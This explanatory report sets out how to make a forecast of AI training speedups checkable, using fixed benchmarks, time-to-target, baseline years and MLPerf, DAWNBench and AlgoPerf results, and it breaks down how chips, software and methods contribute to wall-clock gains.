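# Forecasting how much faster AI models will train: defining the claim with fixed benchmarks, wall-clock time and a baseline year

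## What a training-speed forecast says

A training-speed forecast predicts how long it will take, at some future date, to train an AI model to a stated level of quality. Nobody can check a loose forecast like "training will be ten times faster by 2030", because it leaves out what people will be training, how good the result has to be and which earlier training time the new one has to beat. One way to fill these gaps is to have experts name a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with their own data and measure of quality. The forecast then predicts how quickly a model can be trained to match an earlier year's results on those benchmarks.

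### Training, targets and clocks

In this report, a model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "dog". Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer takes a small random batch of examples, calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) gives 32 records as an example of a batch. An epoch is one complete pass through the data, and training may take many epochs. A training run is the whole process, from the starting parameters to the point where someone stops it.

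A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore score it on validation data, a separate set of examples kept out of training.

ImageNet classification is the classic image benchmark. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. The model has to sort each photograph into one of 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation photographs for which the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses. A comparable language benchmark is English-to-German translation, using about 4.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a long-running machine-translation workshop. It is scored with BLEU, which measures how closely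 the model's German overlaps with a human translator's.

The time it takes to train a model on ImageNet can't be measured until someone defines when training is finished. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then slowly and unevenly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) plots two runs of ResNet-50, a standard image model, that ended with error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. The two curves crossed several times, so which run was faster depended on when they were compared. The paper proposes setting a target level of quality in advance and recording how long a run takes to first reach it, which is called the time-to-target. If the target is 75.9% top-1 accuracy and a run first passes it after three hours, its time-to-target is three hours, regardless of how its accuracy changes afterwards.

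A training-speed forecast is about wall-clock time, the real time that passes during a run. An hour counts as an hour whether the run uses one chip or a thousand. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A run that uses more compute can still finish sooner. In figures that Mattson and colleagues give, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach 74.9% accuracy with roughly 4,000 images in each batch, and more than 80 with 16,000, which raised the computation by 30%. But larger batches let a team spread the work efficiently over more chips, which can more than make up for the extra computation.

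### The example forecast and its open slots

With those terms in hand, the loose sentence about 2030 can become something that looks much firmer. Here is a specimen, made up for illustration:

> A panel names ten benchmarks in image recognition and language processing. By the end of 2030, on at least five of them, a public system will match the best result of 2025 in a tenth of the wall-clock time that result took.

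The arithmetic is simple. For each benchmark, divide the 2025 time by the later time to get a speedup factor:

speedup factor = time-to-target in the baseline year ÷ time-to-target later

The forecast comes true if the factor is 10 or more on at least five of the ten benchmarks. It includes a date, a number and a unit, which makes it more specific than most predictions about AI, but it still leaves at least six details unspecified.

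| Slot | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which result | Whether "the best result of 2025" means the most accurate model of that year or the fastest run to some agreed target |
| Whose time | Whether the 2025 time is what the record-setting team happened to take, or the shortest time in which anyone could then have got the same result |
| What hardware | Whether the 2030 system may use any number of chips of any kind, or has to make do with what the 2025 run had |
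| Which benchmarks | Which ten the panel names, and whether it names them before or after it can see where progress has been quick |
| Which year | Why 2025 is the baseline, and what happens if the 2025 result on some benchmark was unusually slow or unusually fast |
| Who decides | Who rules on the outcome, from what evidence, and what the ruling is if nobody has timed a suitable run |

Any of the first three of these seemingly minor details can reverse the verdict on the forecast. Suppose that at the end of 2030 four of the ten benchmarks have clearly met the condition and five have clearly missed it. The outcome then depends on ImageNet, the only one left. The two ImageNet runs to compare are both hypothetical and use the same kind of chip.

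| | 2025 run | 2030 run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 64 | 640 |
| Time to 90% top-1 accuracy | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to 91% top-1 accuracy | 240 hours | 20 hours |

The 2025 run set that year's record of 91% in 240 hours. The 2030 run reached 91% in 20 hours, a speedup factor of 12, so the forecast is true.

If the panel had set the target a little below the record, at 90%, so that ordinary runs could reach it reliably, the factor would be 60 divided by 10, or 6, and the forecast would be false. If the panel had meant the runs to use equal hardware, the factor would shrink to 1.2, because the 2030 run would have taken about 200 hours on 64 chips, assuming the work divides evenly.

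The "whose time" slot is less obvious, but leaving it unfilled does just as much harm to a forecast. The 2025 team wanted a record for accuracy and had no reason to hurry. Dahl and colleagues measured how much unnecessary training such a run can contain. They tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet twice, once with a budget of 233,333 training steps and once with 186,666, a fifth fewer. The median error was 22.6% for the longer budget and 22.7% for the shorter, a difference barely distinguishable from the ordinary variation between runs. If the invented 2025 run were also shortened by a fifth, it would take 192 hours and the speedup factor would be 9.6. The forecast would then narrowly fail, although nothing about 2030 had changed.

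The ambiguity can be worse in real cases, such as that of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. In January 2026 he could beat the model's score in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, a wall-clock speedup of about 55 times. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that the wall-clock speedup since the original run is 707 times with the hardware held fixed. A forecast of a hundredfold speedup for GPT-2 would therefore be correct by the second measure but not by the first.

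### Why anyone wants such a forecast

Accuracy would be easier to forecast than training time, but the time needed to reach a fixed accuracy can keep falling long after the accuracy record has stopped moving. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and as models get close, the remaining gains become small and hard to tell from noise. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page lists ImageNet records for which the target stayed at 93% top-5 accuracy. The best time was 18 minutes 6 seconds in September 2018 and 2 minutes 38 seconds by March 2020, nearly seven times faster.

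The other reason is that training speed is partly a measure of how fast the field can learn. Dahl and colleagues list more exploratory experiments among the things that lead to better models. If a team's runs drop from ten hours to one, it can try ten ideas on the same machine in the time one used to take.

METR wants to know how much AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are accelerating AI research. Part of the evidence it examines is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 successive records, a 31-fold speedup. Four of the later records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human.

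The speedrun's rules specify several of the missing details: the target, the chips and the text. It is less clear how well its results apply to large models, because the contest starts from a model with 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training at that size probably looks very different from training at 100 billion and above. The list of records also omits every idea that someone tried and dropped, so it is a poor guide to how much effort each gain took.

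### Three public benchmarks that time training

Three public suites (sets of benchmarks with common rules) already record time-to-target, so a forecaster does not have to invent a timing system. The suites differ most in what they let entrants change, so a tenfold speedup would mean something different under each.

The first of these benchmarks, DAWNBench, timed how long a model took to train to a set level of quality. Stanford DAWN, a research project at Stanford University, launched it in November 2017 because the usual speed tests measured throughput, the amount of data a system processes per second, and often ignored the quality of the trained model. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* gives the example of a small image model that processed more images per second when trained with larger batches but ended up less accurate. The required levels were 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, 94%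 accuracy on CIFAR10 (a set of much smaller images) and an F1 score of 0.75 on SQuAD, a question-answering task where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer. DAWNBench also recorded the cost of training and the speed and cost of using the finished model.

Entrants could change almost anything, including the model, the training method, the software and the number and type of chips. Some trained on shrunken images first and enlarged them during the run. That freedom is similar to what "some public system" allows in the example forecast, but Mattson and colleagues point out that it made it hard to tell whether an entry was fast because of better hardware, better software or a cleverer method. Stanford DAWN stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020 and pointed people to MLPerf, which it had helped to create.

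MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite that dates from 2018. A panel of experts chooses the benchmarks. Each one pairs a dataset with a quality target, and the score is the wall-clock time to reach that target, averaged over repeated runs after dropping the fastest and the slowest. The ImageNet benchmark, which has since left the suite, had a target of 75.90% accuracy, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* results page. The June 2026 round included 24 organisations and 95 different systems (MLCommons, 2026).

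Under Mattson and colleagues' rules, timing starts when the system first accesses the training or validation data. The measured time excludes starting up the machines, converting the data into a convenient format, and up to 20 minutes of model set-up. Model set-up is excluded because large systems can finish some of these benchmarks in minutes, so it would otherwise make up most of the measured time.

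MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must train the same model as a published reference version, using mathematically equivalent steps, and may adjust only a short list of settings such as the batch size. They can choose their own hardware and write their own software, because the division exists to compare those. A tenfold speedup in the closed division would therefore come mostly from faster chips, more chips connected together, and better software to run them. The open division keeps the dataset and the measure of quality but allows a different model and training method.

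AlgoPerf reverses this arrangement by running every entry on the same machine, with eight NVIDIA V100 chips, and having the organisers do the timing. It comes from a working group within MLCommons, and Dahl and colleagues set out its design in 2023. Its eight main benchmarks, called workloads, include ImageNet with two different models and English-German translation. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* page lists a target and a time limit for each workload. ResNet-50, for instance, must reduce its ImageNet error to about 22.6% within 63,008 seconds, or 17.5 hours.

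Entrants supply four pieces of code: one updates the parameters, one sets up whatever the method needs to keep track of, one selects the data, and one sets the batch size. They cannot change the model or speed up the underlying software. They also have to account for tuning, the trial and error by which researchers find good settings for a method. One set of rules gives each entry a small number of trials in parallel, and the other counts any tuning toward the measured time.

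The gains under these conditions are much smaller. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. The winner under the parallel-tuning rules trained about 28% faster on average than the organisers' baseline, and the winner under the stricter rules trained about 8% faster than a separate baseline. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) presents a newer leaderboard for the stricter rules, again ranked by wall-clock time. A tenfold speedup by 2030 would be an extraordinary claim if the chips and models stayed fixed, but DAWNBench entrants, who could change both, achieved most of that speedup on ImageNet in eighteen months.

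## What counts as matching an earlier result

The example forecast depends on a 2030 system matching "the best result of 2025". A system matches a result when it reaches a stated target score on held-out (validation) data. The panel has to decide how high to set the target, and the wording allows at least three answers.

The plainest way to define matching an earlier result is reaching the best score from that year. That score is the highest of many noisy ones, so it is probably partly luck, and even the team that got it might not get it again. Measurement also adds noise. With accuracy near 90% on 50,000 validation photographs, sampling error is about 0.13 percentage points, so a record that beats the previous one by 0.1 points may not come from a better model.

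A typical score, meaning one that a competent team got in 2025 with a standard model and standard settings, would be easier to reproduce. But people would argue over which teams and settings were typical, and systems clearly worse than the best of 2025 could make the forecast come true.

The panel could also set the target slightly below a published result. MLPerf does roughly this, and most of its reasons apply to a forecast too.

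### Why MLPerf sets some targets slightly low

Mattson and colleagues ran MLPerf's reference version of each benchmark and chose targets near the best known quality for that model and dataset. They set some targets slightly below published results so that runs would reach them consistently and entrants could use different software frameworks, which carry out the same training in slightly different ways.

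A much lower target would have made every benchmark run shorter. Mattson and colleagues decided against it because some shortcuts, such as arithmetic with fewer digits, speed up training but damage the final model, and the damage may only appear after tens of epochs. A run that stopped early would gain the speed without showing the damage. Early training is also noisier. In five ResNet-50 runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy varied considerably more during the first 30 epochs than later.

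A low target also changes how people train. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* describes training ResNet models on accelerated schedules designed to reach 91% or 92% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as fast as possible. Tuning for the lower score can prevent a model from ever reaching 93%.

Timing a run designed to reach one target isn't a reliable way to measure how long it takes to reach another. The invented ImageNet runs in the previous section have this weakness. The 2025 run passed 90% after 60 hours on its way to 91%, but a team aiming only for 90% might have reached it sooner, which would make the speedup factor less than 6.

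A forecast also needs to state its target as a number, because benchmark organisers change their targets. Between MLPerf's first two rounds, six months apart, the ImageNet target rose from 74.9% to 75.9% and one of the translation targets rose from 21.8 to 24 BLEU. The best 16-chip results still became 1.3 times faster on average, but for the benchmarks with raised targets, that figure compares an easier task with a harder one. A forecast that refers only to "the MLPerf target" could have the same problem.

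### How much the time varies between runs

Even with a fixed target, training time varies between runs of the same code on the same machine, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. To measure this variation, Coleman and colleagues reran the top DAWNBench ImageNet entries from before February 2019 that they could reproduce on rented cloud machines, usually five times each. For each entry, they calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean.

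| Entry | Coefficient of variation | Runs that reached 93% top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-D, one TPU | 2.3% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, half a TPU pod | 2.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, one TPU | 4.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, one 8-GPU server | 5.3% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, 8 servers | 9.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 4 servers | 11.2% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, 16 servers | 12.2% | 100% |

The server entries came from the research group fast.ai and began training on shrunken images, which seems to make the final accuracy less reliable. Most official MLPerf entries varied by less than 7%, although some translation entries that ran on many chips varied by more than 14%.

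Coleman and colleagues conclude that time-to-accuracy is stable, and it is stable enough for comparing systems, since noise of this size won't hide a twofold difference in speed. The noise can decide whether a forecast with a sharp cut-off at ten comes true, but only if the measured speedup is close to ten.

The failed runs are arguably a bigger concern than the variation. One entry reached the target in three of five runs. At that rate, someone who needed one good model would have to start 1.67 runs on average, and a time taken only from successful runs leaves out the failed ones.

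Faster chips are unlikely to remove the variation in training time between runs, because nearly all of it comes from the number of epochs each run happens to need. In one large MLPerf translation entry, epochs took an average of 56.2 seconds with a deviation of 0.4, while runs needed an average of 7.2 epochs with a deviation of 2.1.

### Whether fast-trained models are as good on new data

A team that repeatedly tunes a system to pass a target on the same 50,000 photographs could end up with a model that does better on those photographs than on others. To check for this, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new images from Flickr, covering 886 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used only images posted after the start of 2014, so that none could also be in ImageNet, and had a person confirm each label.

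The speed-tuned DAWNBench models scored between 91.3% and 92.6% top-5 accuracy on the new images. An ordinary ResNet-50, not tuned for speed, scored 92.2%. With so few images, chance can easily move a score by half a percentage point, so the test would have revealed a serious loss of quality but not a small one. On a fresh set of English-German sentences, two speed-tuned translation models did as well as the reference versions, despite training more than 50 times faster.

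Stanford DAWN ran a harder check. The team took one ImageNet model tuned for speed, froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer for three new tasks. The model was about as good as an ordinary one at telling cats from dogs and at recognising butterflies, but 1.87% worse on Birds-200, the most difficult of the three. Although this gap appeared in one model on one task, it is a reason to keep the target high and the held-out data fresh.

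### Why the fastest run is the wrong one to count

MLPerf deals with noise by requiring repeated runs. Mattson and colleagues chose five runs for image benchmarks, enough to keep 90% of results from the same system within 5% of each other, and ten runs for all other benchmarks, where the aim was to keep them within 10%. Entrants drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. Some later benchmarks require different numbers of runs. Dell Technologies lists a minimum of 40 for medical image segmentation and three for a large language model, where each run is expensive.

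MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the noise that remains after averaging at very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others. MLPerf also corrects for luck. If a run needs fewer epochs than the reference version does with the same settings, the organisers adjust its time to the expected number. A forecast that allows any model and any method can't use this correction, because it has no reference version to set the expected number of epochs.

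Without such rules, a team could run its system many times and report only the fastest run. Suppose the 2025 system took 100 hours on average, the 2030 system averages 12.5 hours, and the 2030 times are normally distributed. The true speedup factor is then 8, and the forecast should fail on this benchmark. The table gives the factor the team could expect to report at noise levels near the bottom and top of the DAWNBench range.

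| Runs the team makes | Reported factor if times vary by 2.5% | Reported factor if times vary by 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5, keeping the fastest | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 20, keeping the fastest | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 100, keeping the fastest | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| 5, using MLPerf's average | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the noisier case, 20 attempts are enough to make the forecast come true without any improvement in the system. The standard deviation is 12% of 12.5 hours, or 1.5 hours. The fastest of 20 normally distributed times is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 9.7 hours, and 100 divided by 9.7 is 10.3. If the 2025 time were also the fastest of many, the two effects would partly cancel, but a forecaster can't count on that.

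### How the choice of threshold changes measured progress

Noise can change a factor by about a quarter, but the choice of target can change it far more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argued this in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* about an earlier measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet halved every 16 months.

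Erdil and Besiroglu objected that how much newer methods seem to contribute depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and target. Older methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to have added little. But older methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it, which makes newer methods seem responsible for almost all of the progress.

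To illustrate this, they estimated how long it took for the compute requirement to halve at several levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The last column below expresses each halving time as a yearly reduction in compute.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Implied saving in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 times |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 times |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 times |
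| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 times |

The reported halving times span a factor of ten, but nearly all of that spread comes from the last row, where the target is 88%. The best models of the time that used no extra training data scored about 87%, just below that target. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. The last row implies an implausible 250,000-fold improvement in methods a year because earlier models could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

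This is a strong argument against using the year's best score as the target, since by definition almost nothing that year could reach it. Among lower scores, the choice of target matters much less, at least on these estimates.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to the results of more than a hundred ImageNet models, with compute, data and year as inputs, instead of choosing a single target to match. They estimated that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. A tenfold saving over five years needs a halving every 18 months. At nine months the saving would be about a hundredfold, and at 25 months only about fivefold. So in 2022 the best available history of ImageNet was too uncertain to show whether better methods alone would deliver a factor of ten in five years. The estimate also concerned compute, which does not translate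 directly into hours.

### What happened when AlgoPerf eased its targets

AlgoPerf gives an entry no credit for a workload if it fails to reach the target within the time limit, however close it comes. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis, the organisers tested how the target affects actual timings by rescoring 13 entries on nine workloads after making every target easier by the same percentage. Easing the targets by 12% raises the ResNet-50 target error from 22.6% to about 25.3%.

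At that level, the PyTorch version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. Muon is a training method that computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together, and PyTorch is one of the two software frameworks open to entrants. Just below that level, at 10% easing, this version of Muon was only fourth, and the leader was a version of Schedule-Free AdamW that had been fifth under the full targets. AdEMAMix, another entry, rose from twelfth to second.

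Muon moved from sixth to first partly because easing the targets by 10% made near misses count, so it reached six targets instead of four. As the organisers point out, the overall scores changed less than the ranks did, so the jump in rank overstates the change.

For a speedup forecast, the times on a single workload are more worrying than the ranks, because easing the target score by 10% can change which method is faster. On English-German translation, an older version of Schedule-Free AdamW used 83% of the time limit to reach the full target, while a baseline method on the same hardware used 62%. With the target eased by 10%, Schedule-Free AdamW used 8% and the baseline 11%. Dividing the baseline's time by Schedule-Free AdamW's gives a speedup factor of about 0.75 for the full target and 1.4 for the eased one.

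Easing a target by a fixed percentage saves much more time on some benchmarks than on others. A 10% easing cut the baseline's time to about 5% of its former value on predicting clicks on advertisements, but only to about 75% on language modelling. If a panel set all ten of its targets "5% below the record", some would be very easy and others hard, so it has to look at each benchmark separately.

### Extra data, head starts and partial matches

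The panel may not want to count some results that reach the target, most commonly those that rely on extra training data. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed between 12% and 28% of the improvement on ImageNet to additional data in comparisons where the newer model had trained on a larger dataset. A 2030 team with a billion more photographs could match a 2025 score without a better method or machine. Photographs gathered from the web might also include some of the validation set. Both MLPerf divisions require the same dataset as the reference version, and a forecast should do the same. The 2025 result should also come from a model that used only that dataset.

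A pretrained starting point, one that has already been through the long first stage of learning from general text, is harder to deal with because some of the best-known timing records depend on one. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* describes a benchmark based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, that Meta had fully trained. The organisers first tried their own checkpoint, trained on 32 billion tokens (pieces of text), but runs that continued from it varied too much. Meta's checkpoint had little left to learn from the benchmark's text, so they replaced its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the model had to adapt to the new tokens.

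The resulting time is useful for comparing machines, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to train such a model from scratch. Starting from random parameters only partly solves this. MLCommons' smaller benchmark, based on Llama 3.1 8B, starts this way but uses only a subset of the text and stops at a target of 3.3, which the organisers set by experiment. The GPT-OSS 20B benchmark, added in June 2026, covers what MLCommons describes as a "representative sliver" of full training. In the following round, Google reported reaching one pretraining target in 1.70 minutes with 8,192 chips.

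All of these are legitimate baselines if the later run covers the same part of training. A 2030 run that starts from a pretrained model can't fairly be compared with a 2025 run that started from random parameters, unless the 2030 time includes the pretraining. In practice, hardly anyone trains from scratch when a good pretrained model is available, but a forecast about reusing models would be a different forecast.

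A smaller model with the same score should count as a match, because finding one is a normal way to make training faster and the example forecast is about what any public system can do. MLPerf's closed division excludes smaller models only because it exists to compare machines running the same model. The smaller model may be worse at things the benchmark doesn't test, as the speed-tuned model was at birds. The panel can reduce that risk by choosing a demanding benchmark, whereas a rule about the number of parameters would exclude real progress.

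The last case is a model that matches an earlier result on one metric but falls short on another. MLPerf's image-generation benchmark sets two targets, one for how closely the generated images resemble real ones overall and one for how well each image fits its caption. Tuning a system for only one of these could produce realistic images of the wrong thing, or unrealistic images that fit their captions. MLPerf's benchmark for finding and outlining objects also has two targets, one for the boxes around objects and one for their exact outlines.

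Sometimes a second metric is too slow to compute during training. In a benchmark where teams adapt Llama 2 70B to summarise government reports, the usual metric is ROUGE, which compares a summary with one written by a person. MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training* explains that the organisers instead used the model's loss on held-out reports, after finding a correlation of 0.9 between the two. That correlation is good enough for a benchmark where everyone trains the same model in much the same way. By 2030, teams may use methods for which it no longer holds, so forecasters who time runs by loss should also check the finished model with the original metric.

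### A target clause for the example forecast

With these choices made, the panel can replace "match the best result of 2025" with something that two people would apply in the same way:

Before the forecast opens, the panel publishes a numerical target for each benchmark, on named held-out data. The target is the highest score that the best published 2025 method reached in all five repeat runs. A later system matches it by reaching that score on every metric the benchmark uses, with the same training data and starting point as the 2025 method. The model may be any kind and size. The system's time is the average of five runs after dropping the fastest and slowest, or the median of three if runs are very expensive. A run that misses the target counts as the slowest, and two misses disqualify the system.

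In the invented ImageNet case, if repeat runs of the record-setting 2025 method reliably reached only 90%, the clause would set the target at 90%. The forecast would then be false, assuming the repeats averaged the same times as before.

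## What wall-clock time measures

The target clause specifies what a 2030 system must achieve but doesn't limit the resources it may use. In the invented ImageNet case, the 2030 run had ten times as many chips as the 2025 run, and the speedup factor includes the full effect of the extra chips. Whether it should include that effect depends on what the panel wants to know, and that is easier to decide after seeing where shorter training times come from.

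### Four ways to shorten a run

The wall-clock time of a training run, T, depends on four quantities:

T = C ÷ (n × p × u)

C is the compute needed to reach the target, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Suppose a run needs 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and has eight chips, each with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 10% utilisation it takes 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes, and at 20% it takes half as long.

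Dividing the baseline time by the later time gives a product of four ratios:

speedup factor = (C before ÷ C after) × (n after ÷ n before) × (p after ÷ p before) × (u after ÷ u before)

Because the ratios multiply, a 1.8-fold improvement in each of the four is enough for a tenfold speedup.

The formula is true by definition, since u is whatever share of the peak makes the two sides equal, so it can't explain why a run got faster. But a forecaster who knows two or three of the ratios can use it to calculate the combined value of the rest, which is sometimes disappointing.

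In 2017, for example, one NVIDIA machine with eight V100 chips took about eight hours to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In 2019, NVIDIA trained the model in 80 seconds on a cluster of 1,536 V100s, about 360 times as fast.

| Ratio | 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips (1,536 ÷ 8) | 192 |
| Peak speed per chip | about 1, since both runs used V100s |
| Compute and utilisation together | about 1.9 |
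| Speedup factor | 360 |

Most of the gain came from using more chips. At the 2019 run's efficiency, eight chips would have needed more than four hours. The remaining factor of 1.9 is hard to split between changes in compute and utilisation. If larger batches raised the compute by 30%, as in the figures from Mattson and colleagues, utilisation must have improved about 2.4 times. The eight-hour figure is older than MLPerf, so its target and timing rules may not match those of the 80-second run.

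A forecast extrapolated from those two years would have been badly wrong. It would have required another 192-fold increase in chips, to about 295,000 V100s, for a model that eight V100s can train in an afternoon.

### Speedups without extra chips

Recent MLPerf entries show how much the other three ratios can contribute when the number of chips stays the same.

The largest such gain came from compute. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by the entrants, includes one from the computer maker HPE about the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark. HPE's first run in the open division, on a single rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips, took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up to 150 steps. The warm-up is the opening part of training, when the size of the parameter changes gradually rises. Using a smaller batch as well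 reduced the time to 50 minutes.

That is a 9.5-fold speedup from changing a few settings on the same rack. HPE credits it to choosing settings that fit the size of the cluster, which suggests that the 475-minute run was a poor starting point. If a panel had used that run as a baseline, the forecast would have nearly come true without any new invention.

Better software raises utilisation by reducing the time chips spend waiting. For the same round, NVIDIA merged small operations to keep data on the chip between them, and stopped the chips from pausing for instructions from the host processor. These changes made training 93% faster on GPT-OSS 20B but only a little over 8% faster on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model. NVIDIA also moved some calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Chips have a higher peak speed with shorter numbers, so this gain counts under p if the 8-bit peak is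 used and under u if the 16-bit peak is kept, but the speedup is the same either way.

New chips raise the peak speed, but by less than a forecast of a tenfold speedup would require. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, its new Rubin chips were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as equal numbers of GB300s, the previous generation, depending on the benchmark. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained Llama 3.1 8B in 7.16 minutes on 72 Rubin chips, compared with 13.70 minutes on 72 of the older GB200s.

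### Why adding chips stops helping

In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The chips then combine their results, update the parameters and start the next batch. Doubling the number of chips halves each one's share of the work but not the time they spend exchanging results, so communication takes up a larger part of the run.

Very large models make this worse because no single chip can hold them. Chips have to pass intermediate results to each other, and some sit idle until others finish. DeepSeek-V3 adds a further difficulty because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. It has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (MLCommons, 2026). The traffic between chips comes in bursts, and when many tokens are sent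 to the same expert, the chips holding that expert can become a bottleneck.

Entrants ran the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on clusters of very different sizes in November 2026, so their times show how much the extra chips helped. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, gathers most of the times below, and the time for 256 Rubin chips comes from CoreWeave. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

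| Chips | Time (minutes) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 GB300 | 31.96 | 136 |
| 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 137 |
| 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 236 |
| 2,048 Google Ironwood | 5.03 | 172 |
| 4,096 Google Ironwood | 2.62 | 179 |
| 8,192 Google Ironwood | 1.70 | 232 |
| 256 Rubin | 17.65 | 75 |
| 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 71 |

Increasing the number of GB300 chips from 256 to 1,024 cut training time by a factor of four, which is ideal linear scaling. A further tenfold increase to 10,240 chips cut it by only a factor of 5.8 and used 72% more chip-hours. Google advertises 96% scaling efficiency for its Ironwood chips, but that figure only covers runs on up to 4,096 chips. Doubling to 8,192 chips made the run 1.54 times faster, an efficiency of 77%.

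In a crude model, training time is a ÷ n + c, where n is the number of chips, a ÷ n is the time for work they share, and c is time that adding chips cannot remove. Fitting this formula to the two larger GB300 runs gives c ≈ 0.64 minutes. It also predicts 30.2 minutes for 256 chips, fairly close to the actual 31.96, even though a different team did that run. On this estimate, an unlimited supply of GB300s would make training only about 2.2 times faster than the 1.38-minute record. A tenfold speedup over that record would have to come mostly from better chips, software or training methods.

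Teams can keep more chips busy by enlarging the batch, but that also has a limit. Each parameter update is an average over the examples in the batch, and its random error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a batch four times as large only halves the error. Once the update is accurate enough, extra examples barely reduce the number of steps the run needs, and most of the added compute is wasted. HPE's result shows the same effect in reverse, because with only 72 chips to keep busy, a smaller batch reached the target much sooner.

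Small models seem to reach these limits earlier than large ones. In the June 2026 round, the cloud company Lambda trained GPT-OSS 20B in 96.46 minutes on eight B200 chips, and CoreWeave took 26.98 minutes on 64. CoreWeave was only 3.6 times faster with eight times as many chips, although differences in the companies' software may explain some of the shortfall. If the panel allows any number of chips, the benchmarks with larger models will have more room to speed up, simply because they can use bigger clusters.

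### The latest MLPerf records

The fastest times in successive MLPerf rounds are the obvious evidence for a forecast that allows any hardware. The table compares the records NVIDIA listed in November 2025 with those it listed in June 2026, when MLPerf Training v6.0 came out.

| Benchmark | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min, 5,120 chips | 7.07 min, 8,192 chips |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min, 512 chips | 4.46 min, 1,024 chips |
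| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 12.5 min, 1,152 chips | 17.1 min, 512 chips |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 0.40 min, 512 chips | 0.4 min, 512 chips |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 0.71 min, 64 chips | 0.67 min, 64 chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not yet in the suite | 2.02 min, 8,192 chips |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not yet in the suite | 7.43 min, 512 chips |

On Llama 3.1 405B, the record became 1.4 times faster with 1.6 times as many chips. Chip-hours rose from 853 to 965, so the whole improvement came from a bigger cluster. CoreWeave's June entry is arguably more impressive, although it didn't set the record. It took 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s, slightly less than the November record, with a fifth fewer chips.

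FLUX.1's best time, by contrast, got 37% longer over those seven months, because the largest cluster anyone entered for that benchmark shrank from 1,152 chips to 512. The chip-hours fell from 240 to 146, so each chip was doing more, but a forecast that counted only the June results would record a slowdown. The panel should therefore count the best time up to the deadline, not just the best in the final round.

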